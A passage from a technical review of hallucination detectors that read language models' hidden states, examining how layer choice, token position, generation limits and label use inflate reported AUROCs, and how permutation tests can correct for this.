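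These results fit poorly with Chen and colleagues' finding that layers near the middle work best. The models differ, as do the sampling temperatures (0.5 in their study, 1.0 here). The Llama model also often kept writing after it had answered, so the last token's hidden state could reflect a digression or a repetition. A layer curve therefore describes one model, dataset, token position and sampling set-up.

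Each method came with its own selection rule, so the gap could be smaller for probes than for EigenScore because of the rules, even if probes are just as sensitive to the layer. Testing this would require applying the same rule to all three methods or comparing their whole curves.

Sriramanan and colleagues found that LLM-Check's Attention Score oscillates considerably from one layer to the next, while its Hidden Score is fairly stable. On FAVA-Annotation with Llama-2-7B, the Hidden Score is stable because it is weak at every layer, and even its best layer reaches an AUROC of only 0.584, against 0.723 for the Attention Score. With 167 texts in each class, the usual approximation gives confidence intervals of about 0.52 to 0.65 for the Hidden Score and 0.67 to 0.78 for the Attention Score. These intervals don't account for having picked the best of 32 layers.

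For the Hidden Score, the type of error matters more than the layer. At layer 20, its AUROC is 0.805 for invented content, 0.679 for wrong entities and 0.633 for unverifiable claims. On the full mixture of errors, no layer gets above 0.584. A low AUROC on a new dataset might therefore come from the type of hallucination in the data rather than a poor choice of layer.

A different attention score can be strongest at the very start of the network. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose weights were stored in 4 bits each to save memory. One of the scores was attention entropy,

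$$-\sum_j a_j \log a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the weight that the answer's last token puts on token $j$. The score is the average over a layer's heads. Equal weights on four tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. High entropy should mean that the model found no clear evidence for the answer.

Aiersilan measured this score at the first, middle and last layers only. On HaluEval, where each question comes with a passage containing the relevant knowledge, the first layer did best for all three models, with AUROCs of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. However, the first layer's attention depends on little besides the words and their positions, so the score may be detecting how the answers are worded. In *PARALLAX*, a comparison of answer texts that used no language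 model reached 0.98 on HaluEval, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The first-layer result also didn't carry over to datasets without a passage.

Aiersilan also computed EigenScore, using the final layer, and obtained AUROCs between 0.433 and 0.529. The datasets supplied a true and a false answer to each question, and both get essentially the same EigenScore because it depends only on the model's own samples. The AUROC should therefore be close to 0.5 at any layer, so these results don't show whether the final layer is a bad choice for EigenScore. Aiersilan attributes the result to this mismatch between the supplied answers and the model's samples, and does not count it against the score.

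Results for HalluShift in PARALLAX show why the sign needs checking. The version tested there is a training-free score, equal to one minus the cosine similarity between a response's hidden states at 60 and 85 per cent of the model's depth. With Llama-3.3-70B, its AUROC was 0.31 on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains, 0.43 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. The HaluBench result is far from chance, although PARALLAX groups the method with those near chance. Reversing the sign would raise it to 0.69, about as good as several other methods tested without hallucination labels on HaluBench, but doing so after seeing the result would use the test labels. Because the score uses one fixed pair of layers, these figures can't show whether the reversal happens at other depths too.

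### Curves for supervised probes

PARALLAX reports that DRIFT, its own supervised probe, has an AUROC of 0.741 with a single layer at 20 per cent of the model's depth and 0.898 with one at 85 per cent, on HaluBench with Llama-3.3-70B. The section on layer selection gives these figures next to a citation of earlier work on how models represent truth, so a reader could mistake them for that work's results, but the appendix shows that they are DRIFT's. DRIFT normally uses the differences between hidden states at four layers, which a single layer can't provide, so the version tested here is presumably a logistic regression on one layer's hidden states.

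| Depth | Layer (of 80) | AUROC, TruthfulQA | AUROC, HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 0.611 | 0.741 |
| 40% | 32 | 0.643 | 0.793 |
| 60% | 48 | 0.694 | 0.862 |
| 70% | 56 | 0.709 | 0.882 |
| 80% | 64 | 0.718 | 0.895 |
| 85% | 68 | 0.711 | 0.898 |

On both datasets, the layers tested between 70 and 85 per cent depth are within 0.02 of the best one. A probe at 40 per cent depth would lose 0.075 on TruthfulQA and 0.105 on HaluBench. The HaluBench curve is still rising at the deepest layer tested, so the oracle layer may be among the last twelve layers, and the HaluBench loss may be an underestimate. The difference between 0.895 and 0.898 is too small to be meaningful by itself, since the 95 per cent interval for the full four-layer probe runs from 0.889 to 0.938. On HaluBench, the probe at 20 per cent depth does slightly worse than PARALLAX's text-only comparison, which reaches 0.77.

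*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* shows how much a poor choice of layer can lower a probe's AUROC. It compares probes of the same type trained at layers picked by seven different rules. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC ranged from 0.557 to 0.786, so the layer alone changed the result by at least 0.229. The recommended rule picked a layer with an AUROC of 0.752, which is at least 0.034 below the oracle layer. Across the other datasets and models, the rule usually came closer to the best of the seven.

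They also trained logistic regressions at the layer their rule picked in Llama-3.1-8B and at the three layers on each side of it. At a tolerance of 0.02, the plateau covers all seven layers on TriviaQA, six on HotpotQA, four on CoQA, two on PsiLoQA and one on SQuAD. They conclude that performance consistently falls with distance from the chosen layer, but on PsiLoQA the AUROC is 0.885 at the chosen layer, 0.792 one layer deeper and 0.873 three layers deeper. With 8,103 test examples, that dip is too large to be sampling error. Training may have gone badly at that layer, and repeating it with other seeds would show whether it did. Until someone does this, the narrow plateaus on PsiLoQA and SQuAD are weak evidence that only a few layers carry the signal.

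Aiersilan's probe curves are smoother. They rise through the early layers, level off, and fall slightly near the output. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval, the AUROC stays at about 0.998 from roughly layer 12 to 24. The table below compares the best layer for a linear probe with the best of the three layers at which Aiersilan measured attention entropy. FEVER is a set of claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes.

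| Dataset | Model | Best layer, supervised probe (AUROC) | Best of three layers, attention entropy (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 of 32 (0.914) | Last (0.603) |
| TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B | 16 of 32 (0.904) | Last (0.581) |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 (0.915) | Middle (0.489) |
| HaluEval | Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 (0.998) | First (0.941) |
| HaluEval | Mistral-7B | 18 of 32 (0.998) | First (0.902) |
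| HaluEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 19 of 28 (0.997) | First (0.866) |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 17 of 32 (0.955) | Middle (0.686) |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 14 of 32 (0.960) | Middle (0.580) |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 (0.921) | Last (0.609) |

The probe's best layer stays within a narrow range for each model, while the best layer for attention entropy moves between the first, middle and last. There is no reason to expect them to agree, because a probe can use any direction among thousands of dimensions that separates right from wrong answers, while a training-free score works only if the one quantity in its formula differs between right and wrong answers. The best layer for either method is therefore a poor guide to the best layer for the other.

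Aiersilan suggests fixing the probe at about layer 15 for Llama, 16 for Mistral and 20 for Qwen, and estimates a loss of at most 0.02 compared with the best layer for each dataset. The suggested layers and the estimate come from the same curves, so the loss on a new dataset could be larger. The exact peaks are also uncertain. Each dataset has about 80 test items, a fifth of roughly 400, and at that size an AUROC of 0.914 has an interval of roughly ±0.065. The bands in Aiersilan's plots are narrower because they show only the variation between three random seeds. The difference between model families seems more reliable, since Qwen's probes peak at around 70 per cent of its depth on all three datasets, well past the middle layer.

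Sriramanan and colleagues also trained classifiers on Llama-2-7B's hidden states. On about 100 test texts from FAVA-Annotation, the AUROC was 0.558 at layer 20 and 0.565 at layer 30. That is too few texts to tell which layer is better for a probe, but layer 20, which is close to where the Attention Score peaks, gave the classifier no visible advantage.

### Checking against random layers

A chosen layer can perform well even if the method for choosing it contributed nothing. Comparing it with randomly chosen layers is one way to check. A 2026 study of span-level detection, which marks the hallucinated passages within an answer, tried one random set of layers and found that it matched or beat the layers the researchers had chosen by a heuristic.

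They had time to draw only one random set, so this result is only a warning about the heuristic. A heuristic that beats 80 per cent of all possible sets would still lose to or tie with a single random set one time in five. One draw could not have validated the heuristic either. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, the usual p-value is $(b+1)/(R+1)$, which is at least one half when $R=1$. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random sets, and with exactly 19, the chosen set must beat them all.

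When the plateau is wide, randomly chosen layers can be expected to do well, especially if a method uses several at once. In Aiersilan's HaluEval curve for Llama, about 13 of the 32 layers are on the plateau. One random layer would land on it 41 per cent of the time, and a random set of four would include at least one plateau layer 89 per cent of the time. PARALLAX's four layers together beat its best single layer by 0.011 on TruthfulQA and 0.017 on HaluBench, but its layer test includes no other sets of four, so the gain may come from using four layers rather than from the particular four chosen. For a training-free score, testing other sets takes almost no extra compute once the scores at every layer are stored.

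## Measuring how much the tokens and the window matter

A layer curve keeps the choice of tokens fixed, so it can't show how the score would change with different tokens. That effect can be measured in the same way, by computing the score for each candidate position or window and then bootstrapping the differences. This takes little extra computation. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of hallucination in Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), uses one teacher-forced pass per answer to collect hidden states at the last prompt token and the last answer token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this gives 33 vectors at each position, one for each layer plus the input embeddings.

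It is best to plot performance at every layer for each token position, because the best layer can differ between positions. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, the median best layer for TriviaQA across three sizes of Qwen3 was at 58 per cent of the model's depth for the last prompt token and 68 per cent for the second-last token of the finished sequence. A comparison at one fixed layer could therefore favour a position just because that layer suits it.

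Chen and colleagues compared the last token with an average over all tokens, but their comparison has a worse problem because they changed the layer along with the tokens. A fair test would use the same layers for both. The choice of tokens should matter less on a dataset such as TriviaQA, where most answers have only one or two words and the average covers little besides the last token.

### What each position can contain

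Under causal attention, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the choice of tokens and window limits what a score can detect.

| Tokens read | Text that can affect the score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The prompt | Every answer to the same prompt gets the same score |
| Last generated token | The prompt and the whole response | It may fall in a digression or on an end marker |
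| Second-last token | Everything except the final token | It is a different kind of token if the response has no end marker |
| Mean over the response | The prompt and the whole response | A short error has little effect on a long average |
| End of the first sentence | The prompt and the first sentence | Errors in later sentences have no effect |
| Tokens that state the answer | The prompt and the response up to the answer | Someone has to locate them |
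| All tokens of prompt and response | The prompt and the whole response | Prompt tokens may far outnumber response tokens |

The last prompt token is useful for a different task from the others. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) uses it to predict, before the model generates anything, how uncertain the model will be, which could make it unnecessary to generate an answer. But if a dataset supplies a true and a false answer to each question, as Aiersilan's did, both answers have the same hidden state at the last prompt token, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the formula or probe. If the model instead answers each question once, scores from this position can do well, because some questions are harder than others. EigenScore couldn't use this position in either case, because all $K$ vectors would be the same and every question would look like one on which the samples agree.

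Kossen and colleagues also use the second-last token, which they define as the last token of the response, just before the end-of-sequence marker. If a response reaches a length limit before the model produces that marker, code that always takes the second-last position will instead read the token before the last token of the response.

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes max pooling, an alternative to averaging that takes the largest value in each dimension of the tokens' hidden states across a reasoning step. The rationale is that neutral tokens may dilute a strong signal in an average.

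### How a long prompt dilutes the Hidden Score

The Hidden Score averages over all $m$ tokens of the prompt and response together. Suppose the prompt has 90 tokens, the response has 10, and every prompt vector is at right angles to every response vector. The matrix $H^\top H$ then splits into two blocks, and its determinant is the product of theirs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

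$$\text{Hidden Score} = 0.9\,S_{\text{prompt}} + 0.1\,S_{\text{response}},$$

where each $S$ is the mean log-eigenvalue of its block. If hallucination raises $S_{\text{response}}$ by 0.5, the score rises by only 0.05.

The AUROC depends only on how the scores order the texts, so a smaller shift doesn't lower it by itself. If every text had the same prompt, a shift of 0.05 over the full window would separate the classes as well as a shift of 0.5 in the response alone. Differences between prompts lower the AUROC because they can change the order. Suppose $S_{\text{response}}$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5 in each class, and $S_{\text{prompt}}$ varies independently with standard deviation 0.2. Scoring the response alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. Over the full window, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.9\times0.2)^2+(0.1\times0.5)^2}\approx0.187$, nearly four times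 the shift, and the AUROC falls to about 0.58.

Real token vectors are not orthogonal. If $P$ holds the prompt's vectors, the general formula is

$$\det(H^\top H)=\det(P^\top P)\,\det(R_\perp^\top R_\perp),$$

where $R_\perp$ is what remains of the response vectors after subtracting everything that a combination of prompt vectors can reproduce. The response still has a weight of 0.1, but the weight now applies to these remainders, so a change of 0.5 in the response's own score may become a larger or smaller change. If the subtraction halves the length of every response vector without changing the angles between them, the Hidden Score falls by $0.1\times2\log2\approx0.14$, almost three times the effect of hallucination in the example. A response that reuses the prompt's content could therefore score low, and one that introduces new content could score high, whether or not either is true.

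Restricting the window to the response means dropping the prompt's columns after the forward pass, because feeding the model the response without its prompt would change the hidden states.

Sriramanan and colleagues addressed dilution in another of their scores, the entropy of the next-token probabilities. They computed it over overlapping windows and kept the highest value, so that averaging would not hide a short hallucinated passage. On FAVA-Annotation, this raised the AUROC from 0.538 to 0.569 with Llama-2-7B and from 0.523 to 0.552 with Vicuna-7B. On passages with artificially inserted errors, it helped with Llama-2 (0.744 to 0.770) but not with Llama-3 (0.792 to 0.784). They did not apply this method to the Hidden Score or the Attention Score.

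### Length and position as shortcuts

Longer texts have more windows, so taking the highest window score tends to give them higher scores. The Attention Score also depends on length. If every token spread its attention evenly, token $j$ would put a weight of $1/j$ on itself, and the score for $m$ tokens would be $-\frac1m\log m!$, which is −3.64 for 100 tokens and −4.32 for 200. Real attention is not even, but this difference of 0.68, which comes only from length, is larger than the gap of 0.43 between the true and false dinosaur titles.

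Position alone can be a strong detector. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests detectors on model-written image captions, where a hallucination is a mentioned object that isn't in the image. A score equal to the object's token position in the caption, which uses neither the image nor the caption's words, did about as well as established detectors that use the model's internals. For some models it was the best or second best. Many of the internal scores also correlated strongly with position, so they may depend on position as a shortcut. Answers to short questions may not have this pattern, but reporting the AUROC of the token count and the token position next to that of the score is an easy way to check.

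### Reading the tokens that state the answer

In a sentence like "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) calls such tokens the exact answer and defines them as the tokens that, if modified, would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards.

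They let the models write answers of any length and trained linear probes at several positions. For each position they chose the layer using validation data, which avoids the problem in Chen and colleagues' comparison. They also tested formulas that need no training, such as the lowest logit in the response (a logit is the model's raw score for a token, before it becomes a probability). The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia, Winobias (a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns) and mathematics.

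| Score and tokens | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, second-last token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
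| Lowest logit, whole response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Probes do best at the exact answer in every column, beating the last token by 0.02 to 0.18. Moving a probe by one token, from the last to the second-last, changes its score by 0.06 for Llama on TriviaQA. For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe that reads only the question does better than one at the end of the answer.

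The evidence is weaker for formulas. Taking the lowest logit over only the exact-answer tokens raises AUROC by 0.075 on average, but lowers it by 0.06 for Mistral on Winobias. The same restriction raises the mean logit's AUROC by only about 0.01 on average and lowers it in three of the six columns. Neither formula uses hidden states, so it is still unclear how much the Hidden Score or EigenScore would gain from the same tokens.

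### Stopping at the end of the first sentence

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* offers an approximation that needs less compute and relies on models often giving their answer in the first sentence. A simple scanner cuts the answer at the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an abbreviation or someone's initials. Methods based on hidden states use the last token before the cut, while the other methods use the shortened answers. The table gives average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets.

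| Method | Llama, full answer | Llama, first sentence | Gain | Mistral, full answer | Mistral, first sentence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | +0.226 | 0.714 | 0.740 | +0.026 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | +0.218 | 0.656 | 0.658 | +0.002 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.620 | 0.819 | +0.199 | 0.690 | 0.739 | +0.049 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | +0.182 | 0.674 | 0.756 | +0.082 |
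| Supervised probe | 0.725 | 0.875 | +0.150 | 0.853 | 0.869 | +0.016 |
| Predictive entropy per token | 0.577 | 0.709 | +0.132 | 0.615 | 0.648 | +0.033 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | +0.054 | 0.558 | 0.563 | +0.005 |

Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. Predictive entropy uses the probabilities the model assigned to its samples, and lexical similarity measures how much the answers overlap in wording.

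EigenScore gives the clearest evidence that the tokens matter, because it uses the middle layer throughout. The gains for the probe and for local intrinsic dimension may partly come from a change of layer, since their layer rules depend on the hidden states at the chosen token. The order of the methods also changes, with EigenScore below predictive entropy on full answers for Llama but above it on first sentences.

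The gains are larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because it often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit, while Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stops soon after its first sentence. When asked where in Missouri a radio station is, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains", repeated the claim in a full sentence, then started the sentence again and ran out of tokens at the word "of". A last-token method reads the hidden state of that "of". This especially affects EigenScore, because ten samples can agree on the answer and then digress differently, so their last tokens differ as if the model were unsure.

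The average scores improve, but not the scores on every dataset, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. For Mistral, EigenScore falls from 0.751 to 0.735 on SQuAD, and semantic entropy falls from 0.685 to 0.669 on PsiLoQA. Truncating a response that is already short removes little noise.

### The generation limit as a hidden setting

The researchers allowed 30 tokens per answer. This limit rarely matters for a model that stops on its own, but if a model keeps going, "the last generated token" is the thirtieth, and a limit of 20 or 50 would apply the same formula to a different token. An audit should therefore list the limit with the other settings. It also helps to report how many correct and how many hallucinated answers reached the limit, because a detector could rely on a difference between the two instead of on truth.

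The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. When Kossen and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" rather than the briefest possible answer, responses became about six times as long.

For summaries, the limit was 130 tokens and the prompt asked for one or two sentences. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports summarisation results only for untruncated outputs. Cutting a two-sentence summary after its first sentence would hide any error in the second, so the results on short answers don't justify applying the truncation rule to summaries.

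### How labels enter through the tokens

The truncation rule needs no labels to run, so anyone applying it to new data can fix it in advance. However, the evidence for it comes from the test sets, and the researchers could have adopted it after seeing those results. They compared only two positions, which leaves little room for a lucky choice. The rule also improved probes on three other Llama models by 0.07 to 0.08.

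A more serious problem is that truncation can change which label is right. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", described both as American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". The full answer ends correctly, but its opening is wrong. The description of the truncation procedure doesn't mention whether the researchers labelled the answers again after shortening them. If they did, part of the gain could come from cleaner labels. If they didn't, some labels describe text that the detector never read. (The scanner may not even stop at "No.", because it treats "No. 3" as an abbreviation.)

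Locating the exact answer raises the same concern. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* objects that this requires the reference answer, which a user wouldn't have. Orgad and colleagues report using an instruction-tuned model prompted with a few examples, and such a model could work from the question and response alone, though this takes another model call. An extraction method that does use the reference can leak the label. For example, if it reads the matching words when the reference appears in the response and the last token otherwise, it will mostly read correct answers in the middle and wrong ones at the end. A score could then separate them by position alone, without detecting anything about truth. Orgad and colleagues also chose the last token of the exact answer because it outperformed the first, but they don't say in that passage whether they compared the two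 on validation or test data.

Researchers can also use labels to choose the text that comes before the token. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, put each statement inside a question about whether it is true and read the last token. They picked one of ten question templates by measuring how much of the variation in the hidden states lay along the line from the average false statement to the average true one. That share was 0.073 without a template and between 0.088 and 0.151 with one. Computing it requires labels, and the six datasets they used also appear in their evaluation, so the template may be at the fourth degree for those results.

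*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) goes furthest in using labels, because it trains the token selector together with the detector. Training uses correctness labels from GPT-4.1 to select the most representative tokens in wrong answers and the most suspicious-looking tokens in correct ones. The token setting is therefore at the fifth degree. A training-free formula applied to tokens from such a selector would still have no weights of its own, but its results would depend on every label used to train the selector.

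## Calculating how much selection alone raises a result

Every layer, window or sign that a researcher tries on labelled data produces an AUROC with some random error. Keeping the highest AUROC favours settings whose errors happened to be positive, so the reported figure is too high on average. This excess is called selection inflation. It is easiest to calculate for a score that can't detect hallucinations at all, because its true AUROC is 0.5 at every layer and anything above that comes from the search.

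### The best of 32 useless layers

The first step is to find how far a single AUROC tends to stray from its true value $A$. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, a paper written for radiologists, give the standard error as

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1n_0}}.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random hallucinated answers both score above a random correct one, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random hallucinated answer scores above two random correct ones.

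A useless score has the same distribution for both kinds of answer, so any one of three answers is equally likely to have the lowest score. The correct one is therefore lowest with probability $Q_1=1/3$, and the same reasoning about the highest score gives $Q_2=1/3$. With $A=1/2$, both differences in the formula equal $1/3-1/4=1/12$, and the formula becomes $\sqrt{(n_1+n_0+1)/(12\,n_1n_0)}$, the approximation used above for a layer curve's intervals. With 50 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, this gives 0.058.

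The second step is to estimate the largest upward error among 32 layers. AUROC errors are roughly normal, and the probability that 32 independent standard normal draws all fall below $x$ is $\Phi(x)^{32}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single draw falls below $x$. This probability is one half at $x=2.03$, which is therefore the median of the highest draw. The mean is slightly larger, about 2.07, because the highest draw is occasionally very high. The best of 32 useless layers therefore has an expected AUROC of $0.5+2.07\times0.058\approx0.62$.

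If the sign can also be chosen after seeing the result, each layer offers a second candidate, one minus its AUROC. The expected maximum rises to about 2.34 standard errors above chance, an AUROC of 0.64. Even with a single layer, choosing the sign this way gives a useless score an average AUROC of about 0.55.

| Answers per class | Standard error | Best of 32 | Best of 32, free sign | Best of 320 |
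|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.082 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 167 | 0.032 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 4,000 | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last column corresponds to trying ten values of a constant at each of 32 layers. Sample size affects the inflation more than the number of settings does. Quadrupling the data halves the inflation, while trying ten times as many settings raises it by only 40 per cent.

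Depth alone can still distort a comparison between models. With 50 answers per class, the best of 80 useless layers averages 0.64, so an 80-layer model would appear 0.02 better than a 32-layer one. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the same problem in research on whether different neural networks represent data similarly. Researchers in that field often report the most similar pair of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs.

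The table assumes that the two classes have identical score distributions. A score can also have an AUROC of 0.5 when hallucinated answers score either very high or very low and correct answers score in between. With 50 answers per class, the standard error of the AUROC is then 0.071, the largest value possible under a bound cited in *Generalization Bounds for the Area Under the ROC Curve* (Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues, 2005).

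### Applying the calculation to published figures

LLM-Check's results on FAVA-Annotation come from the best of 32 layers, measured on 167 texts per class. The Attention Score reaches 0.723 with Llama-2-7B, which is seven standard errors above chance and far more than choosing the best of 32 layers could produce by luck.

The Hidden Score's AUROC of 0.584 is only 2.7 standard errors above chance. A useless score would do at least this well about 0.4 per cent of the time at a layer fixed in advance, but about 12 per cent of the time at the best of 32 independent layers. Real layers are not independent, so the true probability lies between these figures. The evidence that the Hidden Score detects anything on the full mixture of errors is therefore weaker than its confidence interval suggests. With Llama-3-8B, its best-layer AUROC of 0.571 is close to what a useless score would average at the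 best of 32 layers.

The D-Score reached 0.670 on Llama-3-8B, presumably on the same texts. The best of a million useless, independent settings would average only about 0.65, so the D-Score almost certainly detects something. It is less clear whether it beats the Hidden Score by as much as the table shows. If Raimondi and colleagues tried ten values of $\tau$, the D-Score's larger search would add about 0.03 to a useless score, compared with the reported gap of 0.099.

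These calculations treat the texts as independent, but FAVA-Annotation consists of pairs. If two texts in a pair tend to have similar scores, the true standard error is smaller than the formula gives. A permutation test can account for the pairing.

### Correlated layers

Each transformer layer adds an update to the previous layer's output, so neighbouring layers usually give similar scores and their AUROCs err in the same direction. If every pair of layers had the same correlation $r$, the expected maximum would be

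$$\sqrt{1-r}\times2.07$$

standard errors, because a shared error raises or lowers all layers together and gives the search nothing to exploit. With 50 answers per class, the best of 32 useless layers would average 0.585 at $r=0.5$ and 0.54 at $r=0.9$. If only neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 and it fades with distance, the average lies between 0.54 and 0.62. The figures in the table are therefore upper guides. Correlation doesn't protect against choosing the sign, though, and even 32 identical layers would average 0.55 with a free sign.

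Because neighbouring layers are correlated, several adjacent layers all exceeding chance is much weaker evidence against luck than it seems. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied probes for the layer at which a signal first appears. They simulated data with 65 stages and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, and added a weak signal from stage 20 onwards. A rule that required three consecutive stages above a threshold reported that the signal began at stage 1.

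They also tested the rule on a protein-structure model with shuffled labels, so any detection was false. Requiring three consecutive layers gave false detections in 12 to 17 per cent of the curves, rather than the intended 5 per cent. Requiring five reduced this to between 4 and 7 per cent. A plateau in a layer curve needs the same kind of shuffled-label check before it counts as evidence.

### A permutation test that repeats the whole search

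Shuffling the labels removes any real relation between scores and hallucination while leaving the correlations between layers intact. The test takes four steps:

1. Store the score of every text at every setting the search covered, and record the highest AUROC, $T$.
2. Shuffle the labels once and use this same shuffle to recompute the AUROC at every setting.
3. Repeat the original search on the shuffled labels, including any choice of sign, and record the highest AUROC.
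4. Do this $K$ times, and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with a maximum of at least }T\}}{K+1}.$$

Gröger and colleagues use this formula and, by the same principle, compute the null distribution of whatever summary the researcher reports. The method is valid for both a maximum and a single AUROC. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that permutation can turn any summary of the data into a valid p-value, provided that reordering the data doesn't change their joint distribution when there is no real effect (exchangeability).

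All layers need to share the same shuffle. Shuffling separately for each layer would make the simulated layers independent, which would make a test for a maximum too strict and a test that counts consecutive layers too lenient, so the latter would accept false detections. The shuffle also has to preserve the structure of the data. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled labels within each protein so that each protein kept its share of positives. Similarly, when each question has several answers, labels should be shuffled within questions, and for the FAVA-Annotation pairs, the two labels should be swapped in a random half of the pairs.

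A common shortcut is to choose the best setting first and then shuffle the labels for that setting alone. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of machine learning on repeated measurements from the same people, measured how often this shortcut finds an effect when none exists. The rate was 10 per cent with four candidates and 24 per cent with eight. Repeating the search for every shuffle kept it at 3.3 and 4.0 per cent, respectively. With one candidate, where there is nothing to choose, the two methods agreed exactly.

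The full test takes little compute for a training-free score, because the scores don't depend on the labels. With 32 layers and 999 shuffles, it requires about 32,000 AUROC calculations and no further runs of the language model. A supervised probe has to be retrained for each shuffle and layer.

A small p-value shows that at least one setting separates the classes better than chance would explain. It doesn't give a corrected AUROC, and the separation could still come from text length. The test also accounts only for the settings included in it, so if a researcher tried three windows and deleted the code for two, the p-value will be too small.

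### Where the selection and the reported result come from

Choosing a layer on the test set and reporting its AUROC on the same set biases the result upward, even when the search is small. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tuned a classifier with only two settings. In one version, they tuned once on all the data and then cross-validated with those settings. In the other, they repeated the tuning within each fold, without the held-out examples. Tuning on all the data made the error rate look lower on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. Many of these differences were about as large as the typical gap between competing algorithms.

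Choosing the layer on a validation set and reporting results on a separate test set removes this bias. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the measured AUROC of a fixed scoring function equals its true value on average, and this applies here because the layer is fixed before the test set is used. The validation AUROC is still inflated and shouldn't be the main result. The choice of layer is also still supervised, so the validation labels count towards the method's label budget.

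A test result obtained this way describes only the setting chosen with one particular validation set. Another validation set might have led to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot repeated the selection with 100 random validation sets and found that the true error rates of the chosen settings varied considerably when each set had 64 examples and much less when each had 256. Estimating how well the procedure works in general requires repeating the selection on several splits, with a fresh test portion each time.

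Selection inflation can also spread between papers through a shared benchmark. Cawley and Talbot examined a popular suite and list a dozen papers that used it. Its standard protocol tuned each method on the first five random splits of a dataset, then applied the median settings to all 100 splits. Because the splits overlap, the tuning data included test examples from other splits. On a dataset of heart patients, the protocol lowered one method's error from 16.7 to 15.7 per cent.

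This bias favoured one classifier over another by a statistically significant amount on five of the 13 datasets. The same could happen with layers, since an erratic score such as the Attention Score has more peaks to choose from than a stable one such as the Hidden Score. Using an oracle layer for both scores therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

Reusing LLM-Check's layers could spread inflation in the same way. If a later paper applies the Attention Score at layer 21 to FAVA-Annotation, it does no search of its own, but its result is as inflated as the original. On new texts the inflation disappears, although labels still determined the layer. Repeated use of one benchmark also increases the number of candidates effectively searched. If ten groups each try a useless score at 32 layers on the same 167 pairs and only the best result becomes known, the table's column for 320 candidates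 applies.

### How much information a layer choice conveys

Supporters of the term "training-free" can reply that choosing one of 32 layers barely uses the labels, since the choice conveys at most five bits of information, while a linear probe on Llama-2-7B fits 4,096 weights. If they are right, a layer search should be far less able than a probe to overfit a labelled sample.

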